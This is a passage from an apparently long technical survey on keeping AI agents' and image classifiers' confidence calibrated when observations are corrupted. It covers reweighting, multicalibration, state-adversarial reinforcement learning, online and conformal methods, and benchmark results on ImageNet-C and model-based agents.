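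| Do returns fall within the predicted range as often as they should? | Quantile calibration, with CRPS for overall quality | Whether the forecasts are sharp, if the evaluator omits CRPS |

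## What theory guarantees when observations are corrupted

Calibration acquired in training holds only for the training distribution. To see what can go wrong when that distribution changes, let p(x) be how often the agent receives observation x, and η(x) its success rate when it does. Among all episodes with confidence c, the success rate is

P(success | confidence = c) = Σ p(x) η(x) / Σ p(x),

where both sums run over the observations to which the agent assigns confidence c. Training can bring this average close to c, and a calibration reward can make accurate reporting the agent's best strategy, but only for the p and η in the training data. The average can move later because the mix of observations changes, or because the same observation comes to mean something different.

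### The same reading with a different meaning

Statisticians call a change in p(x) alone covariate shift. Moving the warehouse robot to the dusk shift was an example, since its success rate in each kind of light stayed the same. But corruption usually changes η(x).

Consider an agent that sends parcels to a left or a right belt, in equal numbers. Its sensor reads the correct side 95% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The agent follows the reading and reports 0.95. A fault then flips 20% of the readings at random. A reading is now correct if the sensor was right and no flip occurred, or if the sensor was wrong and a flip repaired the error:

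0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

The agent still reports 0.95, which is 0.18 too high. Half of the readings are still "left" and half "right", so p(x) is the same as in training.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct belt, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for deferring to a person. If it chooses correctly with probability p, its average reward for acting is 5p − 4, so it should act only when p exceeds 0.8. The average reward for acting is 0.75 on clean readings and −0.15 on corrupted ones, but the agent acts on both. An adversary allowed to flip the same share of readings would do more damage by flipping only correct ones, which would lower accuracy to 0.75 and the average reward for acting to −0.25.

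The error in confidence grows over several steps. If three sorting points must each read a parcel correctly, and their readings are independent, the parcel's chance of arriving falls from 0.95³ = 0.857 to 0.77³ = 0.457. An error of 0.18 for one reading becomes an error of 0.40 for the delivery.

A developer who expects the fault might train the agent on equal numbers of clean and corrupted readings. If nothing distinguishes the two, the calibrated confidence is 0.86. That is right for the mixture but 0.09 too low on clean readings and 0.09 too high on corrupted ones, and the agent still acts on both. Cubing 0.86 to forecast the success rate of a whole delivery also gives too low a figure if the fault, when present, lasts for all three readings. Half of the deliveries then succeed at a rate of 0.857 and half at 0.457, an average of 0.657. Cubing 0.86 gives 0.636 because it treats the three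 readings as independent, although they are either all clean or all corrupted.

### Reweighting for a new mix of observations

Under covariate shift, a developer can correct a confidence estimate without any outcomes from the new conditions. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use labelled examples from the training distribution p and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution q. They give each training example an importance weight,

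w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is large for inputs that have become more common. Because η(x) is unchanged, the weighted squared error on the training data equals the ordinary squared error under the new conditions:

E_q[(f(x) − y)²] = E_p[w(x) (f(x) − y)²].

When the warehouse robot moves to the dusk shift, its daylight episodes get weight 0 and its dusk episodes get weight 2. The weighted success rate is 0.3, so reweighting correctly lowers the constant confidence report from 0.60 to 0.30.

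For inputs such as images, Park and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a 20% chance of coming from training, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies estimated weights to temperature scaling, a recalibration method that adjusts all of a classifier's confidences with a single parameter.

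Reweighting works only if every observation that occurs in the new conditions could also occur in training, as *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) specifies. Park and colleagues also assume that no weight exceeds a ceiling U. Their bound on calibration error multiplies the classifier's excess error by (1 + U)⁴, which is 625 for U = 4 and 14,641 for U = 10, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the new inputs become less like the training inputs.

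Reweighting can fail in opposite ways when observations are corrupted. In the sorting example, the readings have the same frequencies before and after the fault, so every weight is 1 and the corrected confidence is still 0.95. With heavy static on a camera image, the classifier easily detects the change, but no training image resembles the new ones, so there are no relevant outcomes to reweight. Park and colleagues try to avoid this lack of overlap by learning features that make training and new inputs look alike. This is risky with corrupted images because removing the visible difference may also remove the only sign that success has become less likely.

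### Calibration within groups

An agent stays calibrated under any change in the mix of familiar observations if its confidence equals the success probability η(x) for every observation x and η stays fixed. All observations given confidence c then have success probability c, so their average is c regardless of how they are weighted. The warehouse report of 0.90 in daylight and 0.30 at dusk meets this condition. The condition is hard to verify for camera images because they almost never repeat exactly, so the success rate for a single image can't be observed.

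Multicalibration is a weaker condition that developers can check. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed it as a protection against discrimination, under which a predictor must be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

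E[(Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X)] = 0 for every function h in a class H.

If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the equation requires calibration within that group. But h can also vary continuously. If h is the importance weight w, the left side is the calibration error under the new distribution, up to a scale factor. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) made this connection between fairness and shifting populations. A predictor that is multicalibrated for a class containing w stays calibrated after the shift, even if nobody knew in advance which shift would occur.

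*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) analyses a general procedure for achieving this. An auditing algorithm searches for the function h that best predicts the current forecaster's errors. The procedure adjusts the forecasts to reduce those errors and repeats the search until the largest violation on held-out data falls below a tolerance. In their simulations, using more groups and finer confidence bins improved calibration but could slightly increase overall prediction error.

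The transfer theorem also covers shifts that H represents only approximately, but the error after the shift grows with the distance between the true weight and the nearest one in H. The guarantee is weaker for rare conditions, even when H represents them exactly. If the multicalibration error is at most α and a group makes up a share s of the training data, the average forecast could be wrong by up to α / s after a shift to that group alone. For example, if blurred images are 5% of the training data and α is 0.01, the limit is 0.2.

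These results still require η(x) to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues drop that requirement by letting h depend on the outcome as well as the observation. If H contains the ratio p_new(x, y) / p_train(x, y) for every condition of interest, then relabelling the forecasts can't reduce their mean squared error by more than 2√α in any of those conditions. When α is zero, the predictor is calibrated in all of them.

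However, Wu and colleagues point out that a predictor satisfying this stronger condition may not exist. In the sorting example, none exists for an agent that follows the sensor. Its observations are the same in both conditions, so it reports the same confidence in each, but its success rate is 0.95 in one and 0.77 in the other. The agent could be calibrated in both by ignoring the sensor, picking a belt at random and reporting 0.5. Acting would then be worth −1.5 per parcel, so it should always defer.

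*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) studies when it helps to discard unreliable information. In its example, a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to a set of patients, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier may rely on features whose meaning differs between hospitals. If a classifier is calibrated in each hospital separately, it is also calibrated in any mixture of them.

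Wald and colleagues go beyond mixtures by analysing a model with normally distributed features, some of which are unstable, meaning that they relate to the label differently in each environment. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are unstable features, and those environments are sufficiently varied, it must give the unstable features zero weight. It is then calibrated in every environment the model allows. Ten unstable features would require at least 21 environments. By analogy, a robot with a reliable laser scanner and a camera that gets dirty might learn to depend on the scanner. A robot whose observations all pass through the corrupted channel has no stable features to depend on.

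### Corruption that leaves a trace

The sorting fault is hard to handle because a flipped reading looks like any other. Suppose instead that dust causes the flips and leaves specks in the image, and that the training data included specked images. The agent now observes both the reading and whether the image has specks. The success rate for a given observation is fixed again, at 0.95 without specks and 0.77 with them, so a change in the amount of dusty equipment is only a covariate shift. An agent that has learned both rates stays calibrated whatever share of its images has specks.

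| Agent | Confidence, clean / corrupted | Success rate if it acts, clean / corrupted | Average payoff, clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean readings | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.75 / −0.15 |
| Trained on a mixture it can't tell apart | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.75 / −0.15 |
| Trained on a mixture with visible specks | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0 (defers) |
| Ignores the sensor | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 0 (defers) |

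The trace has to reveal the severity of the corruption as well as its presence. If another kind of dust leaves the same specks but flips 40% of readings, accuracy falls to 0.59 while the agent reports a confidence of 0.77. The agent must also have learned what the trace implies for success. A cracked lens may be obvious in every image, but training data without cracks does not determine how far confidence should fall. The agent may still respond sensibly, perhaps because the crack resembles a familiar corruption, but none of these theorems guarantees this.

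### When corruption changes what happens next

Unlike a classifier's mistake, a sorting agent's mistake affects what it observes next, because it sends the parcel to a part of the building where the agent may have handled few parcels in training. Later observations then come from an unfamiliar mix of situations, so the agent's confidence in them may be wrong even if only the first reading was corrupted. Reweighting also becomes harder, because an episode's importance weight is the product of one ratio per step. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about 3,300.

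Zhang and colleagues formalize the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. To the usual states, actions, rewards and dynamics, they add a set B(s) of states that the agent might appear to be in when the true state is s. An adversary ν chooses one of them. The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from s. If both the policy π and the adversary are fixed, the expected future reward satisfies

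Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)].

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the model also covers natural sensor noise.

Suppose an agent's confidence comes from a value function V that it learned on clean observations. Under corruption it reports V(ν(s)), while the correct value is Ṽ(s). The error splits into two parts:

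V(ν(s)) − Ṽ(s) = [V(ν(s)) − V(s)] + [V(s) − Ṽ(s)].

The first bracket is the error from mistaking the current state, and the second is the error from expecting clean observations in future. In the parcel example, the parcel must pass three sorting points, with a reward of 1 for arrival and no discount. Before the first reading, the agent knows where the parcel is, so the first bracket is zero. It forecasts a 0.857 chance of arrival when the true chance is 0.457, because it expects clean readings. If it then misroutes the parcel but believes the parcel is on course, it reports a chance of 0.95² = 0.90 when the true chance is zero, and this error comes entirely from mistaking the current state.

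Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the second bracket under the strongest adversary:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R| × D.

Here D is the total variation distance, the largest change that a permitted corruption can cause in the probability of any set of actions. The bound gives a reason to train policies that act similarly on similar observations, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800. No policy can lose more than 100 in that setting, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. It also doesn't limit the first bracket. An agent could choose the same action in s and ν(s) yet assign the two states very different values, so corruption can distort its confidence even when its policy is robust.

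Zhang and colleagues show how to compute a fixed policy's value under the strongest adversary, given a known model, by repeatedly applying a worst-case version of the Bellman equation. Finding the best policy is harder. They construct a case in which some randomized policies outperform every deterministic one, and no policy that relies only on the current observation is best in every state.

### Inferring the true state

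Belaire and colleagues study a similar gap, which they call adversarial counterfactual error: the value of the observed state under clean conditions minus the value of the agent's belief state under corruption. They train policies to keep this gap small while earning high reward on clean observations. A smaller gap should make the clean value estimate less overconfident, although they aim to preserve reward, not to calibrate a forecast.

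The theory behind their method updates the belief by Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o,

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where T gives the probabilities of the next state. If the agent's model is correct, including its model of the corruption, it can compute a calibrated probability of success from this belief.

A history of observations can then reveal a fault that no single observation shows. Suppose the sorting agent scans each parcel twice, with independent errors, and that a fault lasts for many parcels. The two scans disagree on 9.5% of parcels when clean and 35.4% when corrupted. An agent that starts with a 50% probability of a fault and sees 7 disagreements in 20 parcels should raise that probability to 99% and report 0.77 confidence in a single reading. After only 2 disagreements, it should lower the probability to 3% and report 0.94. This calculation assumes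 that the agent knows what the fault does. If the fault flips 40% of readings but the agent considers only 0% and 20%, it will settle on 20% and report 0.77 when only 59% of readings are correct.

Some methods choose cautious actions without estimating probabilities. In the method of Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, the agent keeps a set M of states that might be the true one. After each action, it works out which states could follow and keeps those within a distance ε of the new observation. It then chooses

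a = argmaxₐ min_{s ∈ M} Q(s, a),

the action with the best worst case. For video games, Sun and Zheng also train a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, on clean frames. It produces several cleaned versions of each corrupted frame, which serve as the set M. The approach assumes clean observations in training and, except in the diffusion version, an estimate of ε.

The worst-case value suits a cautious policy but is not a calibrated forecast, since it is too low whenever the true state is better than the worst state in M. In the sorting example, either side could be correct after any reading, so the worst case of acting is always −4 and the agent would defer on every parcel, even with a clean sensor. Cleaning up images with a diffusion model may improve the agent's actions, but confidence computed from a single cleaned image would not reflect how much of that image the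 model inferred.

### What feedback after deployment can buy

An agent that learns how its forecasts turned out can have much stronger guarantees, although these come from learning in the new conditions and not from calibration transfer. Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, treat forecasting as a repeated game. In each round, the forecaster sees some features and states a probability, and then an opponent reveals the outcome, which it may have chosen to make the forecast look bad. For each probability level p, the forecaster keeps a running average of

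1[forecast ≈ p] × (y − p),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A negative average means that forecasts near p have been overconfident. The forecaster picks its next probability so that neither outcome would, on balance, reinforce its past errors. Marx and Kuleshov prove that such a choice always exists under mild conditions, and that total miscalibration after T rounds is at most √(B/T), where B limits the squared error from one round. With B = 1, the limit is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

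The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it covers every kind of corruption. But it applies only to the average error over all rounds so far. If the sorting agent handles 10,000 clean parcels and then 100 corrupted ones on which its confidence is 0.18 too high, those 100 add less than 0.002 to its average error, so the guarantee can hold even when the agent is badly overconfident just after a fault begins.

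Online calibration alone also permits uninformative forecasts. Deshpande and colleagues therefore recalibrate an existing forecaster for real-valued outcomes and prove that, in the long run, the new forecasts score almost as well as the originals or better. On the public Energy Efficiency dataset, their method reduced calibration error from 0.332 to 0.116. Marx and Kuleshov's framework can also require forecasts to predict the average payoff of each action correctly. This is relevant to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, which Malik and colleagues studied in their 2019 work on calibrated dynamics models.

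Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for sets of outcomes rather than for probabilities. To build sets that contain the true outcome 90% of the time, a developer takes n held-out cases and scores how poorly each outcome fit the model's prediction. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. For a new case, the set contains every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the others, its true outcome's score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The set therefore contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

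This guarantee also depends on the distribution. For the sorting agent, a natural score is 1 minus the probability it gives to a side, which is 0.05 for the side the sensor reads and 0.95 for the other. With enough clean data, the threshold is 0.05, so each set contains only the side the sensor read. These sets are right 95% of the time before the fault and 77% of the time after it. Importance weights can correct conformal sets for covariate shift, but here the weights again all equal 1.

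With feedback, the agent can update the threshold q after every case:

q ← q + δ(e − 0.1),

where e is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 if it did not, and δ is a step size. Each miss raises the threshold and makes later sets larger. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, q stays within a range of length 1 + δ. It follows that after T cases, the miss rate differs from 10% by at most (1 + δ)/(δT), whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. With δ = 0.05, that is 0.021 after 1,000 cases. The sets may still be of little use. When the sensor is right 77% of the time, about 57% of them must contain both sides to reach 90% coverage.

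All of these online methods need the true outcome of every forecast. An agent in a multi-step task receives one only when the episode ends, and may never receive it if nobody checks the result. Deferring makes feedback even scarcer. Once the sorting agent has lowered its confidence to 0.77, it hands every parcel to a person. Unless that person records the correct belt for each parcel, the agent gets no evidence that someone has repaired the sensor. It could sort an occasional parcel itself to find out, but it would lose an average of 0.15 each time while the fault lasts.

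## Image classifiers calibrated on clean data and tested on corrupted data

Image classification is the simplest controlled test of calibration transfer. A classifier makes one prediction per image, nothing acts on that prediction, and a tester can corrupt the image without changing its correct label. The theorems about familiar observations don't cover heavily corrupted photographs, so only experiments can show whether a classifier stays calibrated on them.

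### Named corruptions at five intensities

The standard test images come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its ImageNet-C dataset corrupts the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The corruptions include Gaussian noise, defocus blur, frost and pixelation, each at five intensities. CIFAR-10-C does the same for 10,000 small pictures in ten categories. Researchers have since used ImageNet-C corruptions to train vision-language models by reinforcement learning.

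Every condition contains the same photographs, so a change in calibration can come only from the corruption. Intensity levels are not comparable across corruption types. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) report 75% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 57% with altered brightness but 6% with altered contrast. The benchmark also omits some likely faults. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that it contains no occlusions, translations or rotations, so it can't represent a leaf stuck to the lens or a camera knocked askew.

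### One temperature for every image

The usual way to calibrate a trained classifier is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed. The network computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The confidence is the largest of them:

confidence = max over c of exp(z_c / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

The temperature T is 1 in an ordinary network. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence. To choose T, a developer minimizes the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class), on labelled images that the network did not train on. T then stays fixed. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

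Suppose a two-class classifier scores the winning class 4 higher than the other on every clean image. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + e^(−4/T)), and the classifier is right 90% of the time. Blur reduces the gap to 3 and the accuracy to 60%.

| Images used to fit T | T | Confidence on clean images (90% right) | Confidence on blurred images (60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
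| Clean | 1.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 7.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Equal numbers of both | 2.92 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The blur changes the classifier's scores, but too little. Fitting the temperature T on clean images fixes the confidence assigned to each gap between scores, but blur changes how often predictions with that gap are correct. No single T gives a confidence of 0.90 for a gap of 4 and 0.60 for a gap of 3.

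### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 types of image corruption, each at five intensities. The methods included temperature scaling fitted on clean images, and dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. They also tested an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten networks that start from different random weights.

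Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as corruption intensity rose. The methods had similarly low ECE at low intensities, but at higher ones the temperature-scaled network's ECE rose sharply, while the ensemble's rose less. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
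|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling was therefore better than nothing on these images, but much of its benefit disappeared under heavy corruption.

The Brier score in this study sums the squared errors of the probabilities for all classes. A forecast that gives every ImageNet class the same probability scores 0.999. The single network's median was 0.733 and its upper quartile 0.914, so its forecasts under the worst corruptions were little better than a uniform forecast. Temperature scaling barely changed the median (0.726), but the ensemble lowered it to 0.667, partly because it was also more accurate.

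An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which can lower its confidence on images where each network alone is overconfident. If ten networks each report 0.9, but five favour one class and five the other, their average is 0.5. Networks trained separately tend to agree on familiar images and disagree more on unfamiliar ones. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption, so size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

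The results were different on their advertising data, where the task was to predict clicks and the corruption replaced categorical entries with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than a single network's, although it had the best Brier score. One possible reason is that a random entry looks much like a genuine one, as a flipped reading did in the sorting example, so the networks' predictions are less likely to differ.

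Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, objects to judging ensembles by calibration error. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and a forecaster who considers both equally likely says 50%. Over many tosses of that coin, the forecast will be off by 0.2, even though it was the best one available. Gopal concludes that a good ensemble can fail a calibration test and a bad one can pass. This is a good reason not to treat ECE as a measure of how well a model represents its own ignorance. But someone deciding whether to act on a reported 0.5 still needs to know how often such predictions come true, which ECE addresses.

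### Corrupting the calibration set

If calibrating on clean images yields the wrong correction, a developer can corrupt some of the calibration images. Tomani and colleagues added Gaussian noise at ten levels, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps from its clean value to chance. They fitted standard calibrators to the noisy images and tested them on other alterations: rotations, shears, shifts and zooms for CIFAR-10, and the Hendrycks and Dietterich corruptions for ImageNet.

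Fitting temperature scaling with the noise lowered its average ECE in nine of the eleven networks. One CIFAR-10 network improved from 0.158 to 0.053, but an ImageNet network of the same design got worse, from 0.045 to 0.093. Isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a step function from old confidence to new, improved in all eleven. For a 50-layer ImageNet network, its ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.037. Tomani and colleagues attribute the difference to isotonic regression's greater flexibility. On clean ImageNet images, temperature scaling fitted with noise was about as badly calibrated as the uncorrected network, while isotonic regression lost little.

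These averages need some caution because the study pooled all severities of a corruption before computing ECE, which can let opposite errors cancel. In the toy example, the temperature fitted on both kinds of image gives a confidence of 0.798 on clean images, which is 0.10 too low, and 0.737 on blurred ones, which is 0.14 too high. Both fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where the average confidence is 0.767 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the pooled ECE is only 0.017. Tomani and colleagues also give separate results by severity, which are better evidence and also favour isotonic regression.

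Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, used pixelation instead of noise. They made six calibration sets, one clean and five with increasing pixelation, and compared two ways to use them. The first fits one temperature to all six sets together. The second fits a temperature to each set and applies the one from the set where the classifier's average confidence is closest to its average on unlabelled test images. About 100 test images were enough to choose the set.

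The test on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C excluded pixelation, as well as brightness, contrast and saturation, which had been used in training. Both methods had lower average ECE than ordinary temperature scaling under heavy corruption. But the single temperature worsened calibration at low intensities, as expected from the toy example, while the adaptive choice kept its calibration there. The choice of corruption mattered little on CIFAR-10 but more on ImageNet at high intensities.

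Salvador and colleagues also tested Park and colleagues' importance weighting. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet categories, importance weighting raised the network's ECE from 0.223 without correction to 0.388. This fits the warning that weights fail when new inputs barely overlap with old ones. The adaptive temperature lowered the uncorrected ECE to 0.107 on the same dataset. On Office-Home, a set of household and office objects in four visual styles, its average ECE was 0.143, compared with 0.140 without correction.

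Fitting a single temperature in advance tests whether calibration transfers to new kinds of corruption, although the fit does not use clean data alone. The adaptive method also uses a batch of images from the new conditions, and it relies on average confidence falling when accuracy does. It would fail on the sorting fault, because flipped readings leave average confidence at 0.95.

### Where classifiers stand now

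Calibration under synthetic corruptions may not predict calibration under real changes of camera, place or population. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. In some tasks, the shift resembles a corrupted observation, as when mammograms come from a different scanner or tissue slides have a different stain. Others involve new kinds of animals or objects, photographs from new places, or sketches instead of photographs. Even the scanner and stain tests use different patients or hospitals, so unlike ImageNet-C, they do not hold the underlying state fixed.

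Some methods change how the classifier is trained. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and entropy regularization rewards less concentrated predictions. Without a calibrator applied after training, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and halved the ECE of standard training on two of them. With a calibrator, no training method consistently beat standard training.

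Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, had earlier proposed a more direct training signal and reported better calibration under shift than existing methods. They added a term that rewards a network for being certain when right and uncertain when wrong. By itself, this term favours discrimination more than calibration. If a network is right on 80% of a group of images but can't tell which ones, the term rewards it most for being certain about all of them, although its calibrated confidence would be 80%.

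The most useful addition to calibrators applied after training was a small set of unrelated texture photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues used about a tenth as many of these as ordinary calibration images and gave each one equal target probabilities for every class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical scans that look nothing like the textures. With the textures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a recent method designed for shifted data. Temperature scaling still applies one temperature to every image, so the textures can help it only by lowering confidence overall. That would explain why calibrators with the textures sometimes did substantially worse on data like the training set. On five of the eight tasks, there was a trade-off between calibration on familiar data and calibration on shifted data.

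Calibration improved on both kinds of data when training started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. In a comparison of networks of the same size, the gain came from the earlier training, not the number of parameters. Some of the conditions meant to be new may have been more familiar to these models, since their earlier training covered far more images than the task's training set.

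Ensembles of three models also improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Temperature scaling worked better on shifted data when applied to each member before averaging, and better on familiar data when applied to the average. The texture pictures often made the ensembles' calibration worse. This may be because disagreement between members already lowers an ensemble's confidence, and lowering it further across all inputs makes it too low. Ensembles of adapted foundation models, with each model calibrated before averaging, gave the best results overall.

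### From one image to an episode

An agent's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, change what it observes next, which a test on a fixed set of images can't capture. A tester could imitate ImageNet-C by corrupting the frames of recorded episodes and checking how the agent's confidence changes. That would measure the error from misreading the current state but miss the error from expecting clean observations in future, because the recorded outcomes followed from actions the agent chose on clean frames.

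Temperature scaling can also change an agent's behaviour if a developer applies it to the policy. In a classifier, T never changes the predicted class, but many agents sample their actions from softmax probabilities. With two actions whose scores differ by 4, raising T from 1 to 1.82 increases the chance of the lower-scoring action from 2% to 10%. This changes the success rate that the confidence should match, so the developer has to apply the correction to a separate forecast of success.

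Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of image classifiers makes sense because every classifier is predicting the label of the same image. Separately trained agents act differently and have different success rates, so averaging their forecasts makes sense only if they all forecast the success of one policy.

An agent has the advantage of seeing many images through the same lens, so in a single long episode it could gather the hundred images needed for the adaptive temperature. Those images would not be a random sample, though, and low average confidence might result from entering a difficult room rather than from a dirty lens.

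## Deep reinforcement learning agents in perturbed environments

Unlike an image classifier, which produces a confidence with every prediction, an agent trained from scratch to balance a pole or play a video game usually doesn't produce one. Researchers have to add it to either the agent's model of its environment or its value estimates. The best-known attempt to calibrate such an agent used clean observations. Experiments with corrupted observations have mostly measured reward, or whether the agent's uncertainty reveals that something has changed.

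### Recalibrating a model of the environment

A model-based agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans with those predictions. Its dynamics model T̂(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these probabilities should be calibrated.

Adding one step to the usual training loop can calibrate the agent's dynamics model. After each round of experience, the agent sets aside some of its recorded transitions, trains the dynamics model on the rest, and uses the held-out transitions to fit a recalibrator. For a quantity such as speed, the model predicts a whole distribution, and the recalibrator learns where the actual outcomes fell within it. If only 75% of outcomes fall below the model's 90% quantile, the recalibrator relabels that quantile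 as the 75% quantile. The agent then plans with the corrected distribution.

Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy. Let σ(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state *s* in the long run. The transitions it produces then have probability

P(s, a, s′) = σ(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a),

where T is the true dynamics. Suppose T̂ is calibrated on these transitions. For any state *j*, we can group the transitions by the probability *p* that the model gives to *j* as the next state. Within each group, *j* follows with frequency *p*. Adding up the groups gives

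E[T̂(j | s, a)] = P(s′ = j),

so the model predicts each next state as often, on average, as it occurs. The average of any function of the next state is therefore the same under the model as in reality. The policy's average value is

E[V(s)] = E[R(s)] + γ E[V(s′)],

and replacing T with T̂ leaves the last term unchanged.

The result holds only on average over the states the policy visits. A model that always predicts each next state with its long-run frequency meets the theorem's condition but is useless for planning, because its predictions are the same for every action. The theorem also covers only one policy at a time, whereas planning requires comparing actions, including some the agent has rarely tried. The guarantee no longer holds if a fault corrupts the observations.

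The experiments tested whether recalibration improves decisions. In the simplest one, an agent sees a description of each case, picks one of several options and receives a reward. A standard algorithm, LinUCB, fits a linear model of the reward for each option and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Recalibration made no difference on synthetic data that matched the linear model. On real data, where the linear model was wrong, it raised total reward from 208 to 604 on a census dataset and from 558 to 678 on a forest-cover dataset, with a maximum of 1,200 on each.

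The next task was to order perishable goods for a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Malik and colleagues trained a network on sales of the 100 best-selling items from January 2014 to May 2016, then tested the agent on the following three months. The penalty was the number of units wasted plus the number customers wanted but the store lacked.

| Method | Units wasted | Unmet demand | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
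| Planning with the original model | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Planning with the recalibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Stocking 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

The original model led the agent to order too little. Recalibration cut the total penalty by 18% on these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%.

The last tasks were simulated control problems, including HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged body learns to run. The agent planned with an ensemble of networks and refitted the recalibrator after every trial. It came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps and, according to the paper, needed half as many samples as the previous leading method.

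None of these experiments corrupts the agent's observations. The supermarket test comes closest to a distribution shift, since it uses later months, but the sales records were as accurate as before. Higher reward is also only indirect evidence of calibration. As Malik and colleagues acknowledge, a miscalibrated model can still support good decisions if it ranks the actions correctly.

### From value estimates to a probability of success

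Many agents don't learn a dynamics model. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, predicts the discounted future reward of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It outputs one number per action, with no indication of uncertainty. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways to add an uncertainty estimate.

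Dropout and ensembles both produce K predictions for the same action. Each prediction has a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

epistemic = (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²  and  aleatoric = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ.

Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement between the predictions, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their predicted randomness. Charpentier and colleagues used 80 dropout samples and, separately, 80 networks.

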